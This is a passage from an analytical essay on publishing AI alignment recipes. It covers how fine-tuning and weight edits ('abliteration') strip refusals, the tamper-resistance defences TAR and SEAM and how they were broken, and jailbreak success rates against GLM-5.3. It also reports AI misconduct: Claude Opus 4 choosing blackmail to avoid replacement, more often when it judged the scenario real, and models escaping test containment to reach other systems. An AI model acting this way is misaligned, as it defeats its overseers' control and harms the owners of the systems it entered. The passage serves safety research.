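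The essay proposes that developers publish their training code and procedures, their safety tests, and the results of attempts to break their models. An independent authority, similar to NIST, would decide what counts as alignment. IBM and the NSA made a comparable division in the 1970s when they published the Data Encryption Standard but did not disclose the attack that had shaped its design.

The division can work in AI only if alignment methods add little to capability and other developers adopt them.

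The essay concedes that some alignment methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also make models more capable. It therefore places methods on a spectrum. At one end are tools for examining a model's internal workings, safety tests and monitoring systems, which it says developers can publish freely because they add little capability. For methods that improve both alignment and capability, it recommends removing the details that matter for capability where possible and otherwise accepting a small strategic disadvantage. This weakens the essay's own claim that publication brings no strategic disadvantage, and whether the disadvantage is small depends on how much post-training can improve capability.

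### What Z.ai changed in GLM-5.3

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is unusually good evidence on this point. According to Z.ai's documentation for *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all the improvements came from post-training. The company's launch post, which Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes, opens with "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3."

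The improvements were large. The model card for *GLM-5.3* gives these scores, mostly from Z.ai's own tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Complete long tasks on a computer's command line | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE | Make extended changes to software | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| CyberGym | Find and confirm security flaws in source code | 77.2 | 84.5 |
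| ExploitBench | Work out how to exploit real flaws | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym | Complete as many of 869 exploitation tasks as possible in six hours | 39 | 130 |

Independent test results are consistent with this. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a report by the education company deeplearning.ai, notes that GLM-5.3 scored seven points higher than GLM-5.2 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from nine evaluations. That put it level with the leading open-weight model of the time.

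Z.ai achieved this mainly through reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces. In one, the model had a machine-learning engineer's tools and documents and had to find why a training system was slow, fix it, and prove that it still worked. According to *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, the company used tens of times as many long-running task environments as before and trained for much longer. It could not build that many by hand, so it had AI agents build the environments and, for some tasks, the programs that determine whether the model earns a reward.

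Z.ai deliberately included exercises in finding security flaws in the model's training, though it calls the cybersecurity gains "emergent". The skill grew surprisingly fast with more training, and the model unexpectedly began to plan complete attacks as well as find individual flaws. The company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged it would have no control over what people did with the weights after release.

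After GLM-5.3, no policy can treat post-training as the safe part of development. Read literally, the essay's proposal to publish "training code and procedures" would cover much of what Z.ai did. But Z.ai was training for coding and security work, so its results don't imply that example refusals or a written charter would make a model better at hacking.

The parts of a recipe differ in how much they add to a model's capabilities. A written constitution adds none by itself. In tests by Maiya and colleagues, character training left most scores roughly unchanged and lowered a few. The general preference data for Apertus also improved the model's mathematics. Z.ai's task environments, combined with longer training, more than doubled a score for exploiting security flaws. A developer could publish a constitution or a character training method with little effect on anyone's capabilities, but would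 have to think harder about releasing preference data or task environments.

Z.ai's handling of rewards is difficult to classify as either alignment or capabilities work. A model in training often finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Preventing it is a standard alignment problem. Z.ai had agents write the checking programs without seeing the reference solutions, studied how the models tried to find shortcuts, and closed those shortcuts. Each checker also had to accept a correct solution and reject untouched or unfinished work. The company says this made the rewards reliable enough to train on directly. A good defence against reward hacking therefore makes it easier to train a model on almost any skill, and removing the capability-relevant details from a paper about it would remove the method too.

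Withholding the data may be more practical than withholding the method. Z.ai built on two open-source tools, slime and SAO, according to SiliconANGLE, which means much of its training software was already public. Z.ai says that as models improve, the hard part of post-training shifts from the model to the environments, and it has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3. A developer could similarly publish its principles, safety data and general software while withholding its most powerful training tasks. Outsiders could then check the safety stages but not repeat the whole run, so they might miss problems that show up only across stages, like the one the Apertus team had to trace after its charter training.

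Even with a perfect separation, a method that gives a model good character can also give it a bad one. One of the 11 characters in Maiya and colleagues' experiment was a saboteur that hides harmful suggestions in plausible advice. Its training differed from that of the other characters only in the written statements and the material generated from them. The team restricts access to the weights of risky characters, but it published the code and the full text of every constitution, so a competent person could rebuild the saboteur.

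### Whether other developers adopt published safeguards

The proposal to share alignment methods also assumes that rivals will use them. Some evidence suggests that developers learn from each other. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds that companies with closed models frequently adopt techniques and safety practices from open-weight work, and that improvements in closed systems often inform open research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that major developers have begun to use protections that researchers proposed for open models, and gives OpenAI's gpt-oss as its example.

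Public institutions have also used ideas published by companies. In 2022, Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and Maiya and colleagues based their work on it. These adopters already wanted to do alignment research, though, so we can learn little from them about developers who don't.

Z.ai is a more informative case because it was competing hard with American companies. Interconnects reports that Z.ai screens requests to its own service with a classifier, monitors the model's written reasoning, and gave selected security partners early access. Researchers had already discussed all of these measures publicly. Z.ai may have taken them from that literature, developed them itself, or responded to pressure from customers and officials, and its announcement does not show which.

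The evidence against widespread adoption comes from a review by Casper and colleagues of what open-weight developers report about their safety work. Most developers reported nothing about training their models to resist tampering, testing the effects of tampering, or tracing where copies go. Of five image and video generators that the review highlights, only two had reports that mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Some developers may do this work without reporting it. Still, researchers had been publishing methods for years, and if adoption were common, more developers would presumably report it to get the credit.

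Incentives probably explain much of the pattern. DPO spread quickly because it needed little compute and made models more useful. A company can sell a model that follows instructions or tells the truth more reliably. It gains much less from a safeguard that protects other people from its customers, who may dislike the safeguard. Publication makes such a safeguard easier to adopt, which should matter most to small teams that want one but can't afford to develop it, while rivals that don't want one can ignore the paper.

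### The case for withholding alignment research too

Some contributors to LessWrong would publish much less. They argue that building an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) is harder than building one of any kind. Almost every useful idea about AI helps with both capability and alignment, but far more people and money go into capability, so publishing an idea helps capability more. On this view, a researcher should keep a result private unless it helps alignment more than capability, even if the difference is small.

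A related worry is that "alignment" can mean training a model to do what its developer wants, which is useful to every developer, including reckless ones. Such training makes AI more profitable, which attracts investment in stronger systems. If it does not carry over to much more capable models, it speeds up AI development without making those models safer.

Other contributors replied that ideas that advance capability are very hard to come up with, and that safety researchers tend to overestimate their own ideas. The field already has too many ideas and doesn't know which ones work. Secrecy also does harm, because people who are afraid to discuss their work think less clearly about it and don't learn when they are wrong. Even the advocate of silence accepted that alignment researchers had no good system for sharing work privately.

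These replies are more persuasive about ideas in papers than about full recipes. If knowledge of what works is the scarce thing, a recipe with its data, settings and measured results supplies it. The Olmo 3 team's search over update sizes is a small example. But the argument for withholding recipes depends on a secret staying useful long enough to matter. Large companies employ many people to find good training settings, so keeping those settings from the public may do little to slow the companies while depriving universities of the information.

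*When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous*, another LessWrong essay, warns instead about what future models could learn from safety research. Developers train new models on internet text, which includes papers about how earlier models misbehaved and how researchers caught them. The essay calls this material an "adversarial training manual". A later model with harmful aims could learn from these papers which behaviour would expose it, recognise when it is being tested, and behave well until the test ends.

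As evidence, the essay cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. The model did so in 55.1% of the cases where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. This is a good reason to worry about models that can recognise tests, but it does not show that they learned to do so from published safety research, since they may recognise a scenario simply because it looks artificial.

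The mechanism is still plausible. Maiya and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's apparent beliefs by training it on invented documents about what AI assistants believe. But the worry applies mainly to accounts of failures and tests, and much less to the principles, preference pairs and code in an alignment recipe. Developers can also address it by publishing how a test works while keeping the questions private.

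Researchers could also remove papers on safety testing from the pre-training data. One filtering method that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the papers and one without, would show whether training on them makes a model better at recognising tests. Researchers outside the large companies could run that experiment only with a complete set of pre-training data and the code to use it, which Olmo 3 and Apertus provide.

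## How well trained safeguards survive further training

Other developers can copy a published recipe for refusals, but the refusals may not last once a model trained with it is released. Some people who download models use *safety-removal fine-tuning*, further training that makes a model stop refusing. The value of a refusal recipe for open-weight models therefore depends largely on how much further training the refusals survive.

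### The removal studies of 2023

Early tests suggested that safeguards survive very little further training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, studied Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could fine-tune. Fine-tuning on ten examples, costing less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo follow nearly any harmful instruction, although developers use thousands or even millions of examples to train refusals. The team told OpenAI about the results before publication.

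Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on harmless data, as a business might to adapt a model to its work. This weakened the refusals too, but less. The reason may be that the model forgets earlier training as it learns something new, or that training it to be more helpful works against training it to refuse. In the team's example, the makers of a chatbot for high school students might trust the original safety training and not notice that their own changes had undone part of it.

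Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, tested a larger model that Meta had invested heavily in making safe. For less than $200, they cut its refusals of harmful requests to about 1% on two tests. The model did about as well as before on two tests of general ability, which makes the result more worrying because an attacker would still have a capable model.

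These models are now old, but the general finding still holds. Bengio and colleagues concluded in 2026 that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that researchers have found it hard to make models robustly resist harmful retraining. They expect many users to lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and worry mainly about highly motivated attackers. They also say nobody has good evidence on how well the proposed defences work in the real world.

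Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), offer one explanation for the low cost of removing safeguards. Fine-tuning, they say, rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. If so, a model that refuses to explain something still has the ability to explain it, and a little more training brings the explanation back. A developer could try to make the wrapper harder to remove, or keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all.

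### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) takes the first approach. Its method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. TAR simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, measures how harmful the model would become, and adjusts the original weights to make that outcome less harmful. It repeats this hundreds of times with different simulated attacks.

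The method looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[ L_TR( attack(θ); D_TR ) ] + λ₂ · L_retain( θ; D_retain )

The first term covers safety after an attack:

- attack(θ) is the set of weights that a simulated attack produces from θ.
- D_TR is a set of texts or requests on the subject the developer wants to restrict.
- L_TR is a penalty, measured on D_TR, that grows as the attacked model becomes more harmful.
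- E is the average over the simulated attacks.

The second term protects ordinary ability. D_retain is a set of harmless text, and L_retain is a penalty for getting worse at it. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms. The second penalty has two parts:

L_retain = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² ]

Here x is a piece of harmless text, and E is now the average over such texts. L_LM is the model's usual error in predicting the next word. The model's internal activity as it processes x is h(x), and h₀(x) is its activity on the same text before TAR training. Penalizing the squared distance between them discourages changes to how the model processes ordinary text.

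Calculating exactly how each weight affects the outcome of a whole simulated attack would take a lot of computation. The training method therefore treats the attack as a fixed change added to the weights, calculates the best correction for the attacked model, and applies that correction to the original model.

The choice of L_TR makes a large difference. When the team tried to make the attacker's training error as high as possible, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, where a *step* is one small adjustment of the weights. The error then fell and the attack succeeded. For dangerous knowledge, it worked better to reward uncertainty, so that the attacked model spreads its probability widely over possible next words. For refusals, the team used direct preference optimisation, with the refusal as the preferred answer.

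The team tested the knowledge version on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The multiple-choice questions covered expert knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks but were not dangerous themselves. Each question had four options, so guessing scores 25%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the fourth column is an average over up to 26 attacks.

| Restricted subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge without and with TAR |
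|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

Attacks brought the biosecurity score back above 60% with four other defences, so TAR was a real advance. But TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by more than ten points on average, which few developers would accept in a product.

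TAR did much less to protect refusals, and it made the model considerably worse at conversation. After attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR's protection varied with the type of attack and was weaker against some types that the training had not simulated. They think developers can patch such gaps as they find them. O'Brien and colleagues cite two outside teams who found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run.

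Casper and colleagues see the same pattern across the field. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams run the tests, even the best defences last only several hundred steps. The other teams' results are the better guide because an attacker can try methods the designer did not think of.

### Making harmful training damage the model

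*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) accepts that an attacker can retrain the model and presents a method, SEAM, meant to make the retrained model useless. SEAM changes the weights so that training on harmful answers also damages the model's general ability.

It relies on gradients. A gradient has one number for each weight and describes how the model's error would change if that weight moved slightly. Write g_a for the gradient on harmful answers and g_b for the gradient on ordinary ones. To make the model better at harmful answers, an attacker moves the weights a small distance in the direction opposite to g_a. If η is the size of the step, the error on ordinary tasks changes by about

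−η (g_a · g_b)

The product g_a · g_b is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones. SEAM trains the model so that they point in opposite directions. Each training step towards harmful answers then increases the model's error on ordinary tasks.

The full method minimises

L = L_ul + α L_up + β L_sd

L_sd measures how similar the two gradients are, and lowering it makes attacks damage the model's general ability. When this term was left out, attacks no longer did that damage. L_ul moves the model away from harmful answers before release, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. L_up trains the model to refuse harmful requests and also keeps it stable. Without it, the defence itself reduced the model almost to guessing. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

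SEAM reduces a model's ordinary ability much less than TAR does. On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, it lowered the average score on four general tests from 51.6% to 50.8%. The defended model also learned harmless new tasks about as well as the original, so a business could still adapt it.

In one experiment, the team trained the defence on seven categories of harm and attacked it with material from other categories, at five strengths. The strongest attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness score to 77.5% and left its general ability at 48.9%. The defended model scored zero for harmfulness, but its general ability fell to 26.6%, close to the score from guessing on some tests.

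Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% while general ability stays above 30%. They report that none of the attacks in their main comparison succeeded. One of the five attacks with unfamiliar categories did succeed, with harmfulness of 11.7% and general ability of 49.7%. The undefended model's harmfulness reached 27.1% in the same test, so the defence reduced the harm but did not prevent the attack from succeeding.

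The team tried some attacks that took account of the defence, but none designed to train a specific harmful skill while preserving general ability. It also had too little computing power to test very large models.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) reported that simple methods raised harmful compliance from below 10% to between 16% and 96% in models defended with TAR or SEAM.

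### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues argue that it is hard to remove knowledge from a model after pre-training so thoroughly that an attacker can't recover it. They therefore removed documents related to biological threats from the training data before pre-training began. This filtering is meant to keep the model from learning the material, whereas refusal training affects only which requests it answers.

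Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for a list of specialist terms and passes those with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the collection. A small language model then screens the rest for removal. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the restricted subject, and the team saw no loss on tests of unrelated ability. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about that subject, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences in the comparison. Harmless further training did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the other defences.

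The 10,000 steps are less reassuring than they sound because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more for little extra money. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, estimate that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Good training material may be harder to obtain. The research dataset used in these tests and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and the dataset contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Assembling the dangerous material itself would probably take more expertise. It is unknown how much this would slow an attacker, because nobody has measured how the effort put into a dataset relates to the harm it can do.

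The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the user supplied one. Adding circuit breaking, another defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, made them much worse at this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage can read it without a model's help. That is a fair point about a single fact but a weaker one about a long project, where a capable model could find, compare and apply many sources. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model without knowledge of a field would search it less well, as human non-experts do, but they know of no direct test on large models.

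The team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on the restricted subject. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

These models were small, had not been trained to hold conversations, and were tested on only one subject. Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. Cybersecurity is a difficult case because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Filtering does little to shape behaviour, so a developer who wants a model to refuse still has to train refusals, which remain easy to remove.

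### Testing a model as if its safeguards had gone

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone would remove the safeguards and tested what the model could do without them. Altered versions of earlier open models were already circulating. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which OpenAI's own staff ran on the larger gpt-oss model.

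They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while keeping the model's general ability. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two performed about equally on average. The altered model scored about three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1.

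In cybersecurity, the extra training helped little, and every version scored below o3. In the hardest tests, the models had to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network, and none succeeded without hints.

OpenAI concluded that the release would add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already get from open models, and this finding contributed to its decision to go ahead. That conclusion is about *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases can each add a little risk and still produce a large total, so developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

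OpenAI had an interest in the result, but some of its choices made gpt-oss look more dangerous compared with rival open models. For example, it did not give those models the same extra training. On the other hand, the training data was limited, and a better-prepared attacker might have drawn more capability from the model. Most of the tests also used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks.

The cybersecurity findings are out of date for open models in general because they predate Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which made large gains in exploiting security flaws. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level.

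The tests also help explain why filtering seemed to fail in gpt-oss. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss scored about the same in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. The remaining material was evidently enough for gpt-oss to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues had tried to remove nearly all such material, so the two results are compatible.

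Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. This omission is serious because testing only how often the released model refuses gives little information about what people can do with it a week later.

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) builds the same assumption into a defence. The defence targets direct edits to the weights that remove refusals, and leaves most further training to other methods. The released model behaves normally, but after such an edit it often gives fluent, confident answers in which a critical detail is wrong. An attacker who cannot tell which answers are wrong may waste a lot of time and money.

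In seven of the eight models tested, a judge model classified between 51% and 90% of the edited model's answers to hazardous requests as having a flaw that would make the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same kind of edit.

A persistent attacker could still recover a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests tested on one model, and for considerably more on some others. Someone with a reliable outside source could also check the answers. Russinovich adds that developers would need to supervise the false answers more closely before using the method, because a wrong procedure may still be unsafe.

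### What this means for publishing recipes

Publishing these defences worked much as cryptographers would expect. Tamirisa's and Wang's teams released their code, and other researchers tried to break the defences and found that the original results had been too optimistic. If companies had kept the same methods private, customers and governments might still be relying on them.

A published defence can also depend on the developer withholding something. Russinovich's method fails if the undefended version of the model is public, because an attacker can use that version instead. The same is true of TAR, SEAM and any other defence added late in training. If the Apertus or Olmo team added such a defence, the copy of the model it releases from the previous training stage would not have it.

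Filtering fits better with that kind of openness, because every copy of the model lacks the filtered knowledge. The sensitive part is the removed text, which would make it easier to put that knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but withheld the documents they had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described their worst-case tests only in outline and did not release the altered models, so outsiders can discuss their reasoning but cannot repeat the tests exactly.

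No defence for open weights is yet as trusted as a well-tested cipher. These defences fall short of Kerckhoffs's principle, since outside testers who knew the methods have usually broken them quickly. Researchers also lack an agreed way to measure success. Casper and colleagues note that some count training steps, while others count text, computing power or effort, and that a defence can withstand one type of attack but fail against another. Biham and Shamir could estimate how much data their attack on the Data Encryption Standard needed, but nobody can yet give a comparable figure for the minimum resources needed to break a defended model.

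## Recorded misuse and how much a published recipe adds

OpenAI tested gpt-oss on the assumption that someone would remove its refusals, and people have since published thousands of altered open-weight models. An altered model may still be too weak to help with a serious attack, and people may never have used a capable one for that. Even clear evidence of harm from open weights would not show how much a published alignment recipe contributed, because someone with the weights may not need the recipe.

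### Altered models in circulation

Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with their safeguards removed in July 2026, according to Chris Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could be used for cyber attacks* (Transformer, 2026).

A count like this is a rough measure of supply. The same altered model can appear several times in different sizes and file formats, and many of the original models may be too weak to help with anything dangerous. Some of the people who download them are novelists or security researchers who are tired of refusals. But a single capable altered model can supply everyone who can find it.

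A common way to remove a chat model's refusals is to edit its weights directly, which hobbyists call *abliteration*. Arditi and colleagues (2024) described the basis for it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared the internal activity of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests, and in each found a single pattern that accompanied refusal. When they edited the weights so that the model could no longer produce the pattern, it mostly stopped refusing, and its other abilities changed little.

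*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers edited Z.ai's GLM-5.3 so that it stopped refusing most harmful requests. The model had refused more than 90% of them. After the edit it refused about 3% on one standard test, 2% on another and 12% on a third, with almost no loss of ability. The researchers' first attempt took about 2,200 chip-hours, or $4,400, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the study by the web-hosting company Donweb. Most users can avoid that expense, because several developers had put their own altered versions online within days of the release.

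None of this required Z.ai's alignment recipe, because abliteration works by examining the finished weights.

### What the models can do in tests

GLM-5.2, the June 2026 predecessor, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI judged the model to be only a few months behind leading closed models on such tasks.

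The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, got a more mixed result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added the best of 30 publicly known *jailbreaks* (wordings meant to get around refusals). The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

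CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a test based on recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. In each task, the model receives a vulnerable version and the fix, and tries to build the most powerful *exploit* (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) it can. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Security professionals also build exploits, to prove that a flaw matters, so nothing in such a task marks it as criminal. The model had evidently learned to refuse requests that sounded malicious, which an attacker can avoid by leaving out the motive.

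GLM-5.2 was better at protecting its own user. None of 31 public attacks hijacked it through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI tested the model with its refusals intact and calls the results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

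GLM-5.2's skill at attacks was still limited. On the full ExploitBench, it earned 21.4% of the available credit, against 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* rates GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing, and about equal on narrow tasks to a closed model released four months earlier. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security research firm Irregular, reports that the model solved none of the firm's long attack scenarios, though it often completed the early stages.

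GLM-5.3 did better than GLM-5.2. In Anthropic's version of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks drawn from other software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 never did. In another test, with less than an hour of a human expert's attention over one day, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

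Fasano and colleagues also tried three ways around GLM-5.3's refusals in simulated attacks.

| Method | What the tester did | Success | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | Claimed to be an agent in an authorised security exercise | 64% | The ability to send requests |
| Pre-filled reasoning | Wrote the opening of the model's reasoning for it | 92% | Control over the text that the model continues |
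| Abliteration | Used a copy with edited weights | 100% | The weights |

The simulation never ran any code. The news site The Decoder pointed out that it measured whether the model would cooperate, and that an actual attack might still have failed. None of the methods worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. But outsiders cannot edit Claude's weights, so the comparison partly reflects the difference between a hosted model and a downloaded one and is not a clean test of which company trained better refusals.

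Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with open ones, so it benefits when customers and officials think open models are dangerous. The software developer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, acknowledges the financial motive but thinks the company is right in this case. Other testers' results support the capability finding, though not every detail. Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI's own September assessment, which called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. CAISI put it about four months behind the best American models.

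In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

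Scores from different testers are hard to compare because they depend on the models, the number of attempts and the tools that testers supply. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint British and American evaluation in which the most capable closed models took full control on an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. In Anthropic's runs, Mythos Preview succeeded in fewer than one attempt in seven.

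GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview but still trails the best closed models. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own figures for a six-hour test of attack development, in which Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks, nearly twice as many as GLM-5.3. Kimi K3, a leading open model from another Chinese developer, was weaker than GLM-5.3 and took full control on none of the 41 tasks. CAISI reports that in an attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

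### Attacks on computer systems

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the agency did not consider them novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

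Seven weeks earlier, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had found little public evidence that anything had changed in the month or more since Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. He suggested that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model, the world would have been more or less fine, with more incidents but no sudden leap. Lambert has worked on the open Olmo models, so he isn't neutral either. He also said he had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the answer would take years to emerge.

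The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Lambert looked for serious attacks with one model, and much of the period the British agency describes came after he wrote. The agency counted a wider class of attacks, some of which used resold access, and it didn't attribute the rise to GLM-5.3. More attacks of a familiar kind would fit Lambert's prediction. Together, the accounts support the view that cheap models, including open ones, have increased the volume of ordinary attacks. They do not show that altered open models have enabled a kind of attack that defenders could not otherwise have faced.

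Lambert also points out that public reports attribute most existing attacks to closed models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody has equivalent records for models run on criminals' own computers. The security researcher Joshua Saxe stresses the privacy of running a model locally in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that most of the criminal economy does not depend on any one difficult task, so a private assistant that is fairly good at many tasks could matter more than one that is brilliant at writing exploits.

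Some closed models have caused harm without any criminal involvement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test in July 2026 and reached Hugging Face's working systems. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These incidents were failures of containment, and withholding weights or recipes would not have prevented them.

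Lack of skill has also limited attackers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (June 2026) reported that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs found in use were poor. That was before GLM-5.3, and a better model can make up for some of what its user doesn't know.

### Sexual abuse imagery and fake nudes

The best-documented harm from altered open models involves images. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and helps remove child sexual abuse material, examined a dark-web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law. They warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, undetected. Videos followed as the technology improved, and the charity identified 13 AI-generated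 abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

Adults are targets as well. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models adapted to depict particular people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times. Of these variants, 96% depicted women, and many had descriptions indicating that they were intended for making sexual imagery without consent. The targets ranged from celebrities to people with small social media followings.

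This evidence is stronger than the evidence on cyberattacks partly because the output itself is the harm. An analyst who finds an illegal image doesn't have to establish whether an AI model contributed to a later event. But the analyst often can't trace the image to a particular model.

The safeguards also differed from a language model's. Stable Diffusion, the open image model that started much of this in 2022, came with a separate filter that users could switch off. People who adapted it for abuse mostly taught it to depict something new, such as a particular person's face, so they often had no trained refusal to remove.

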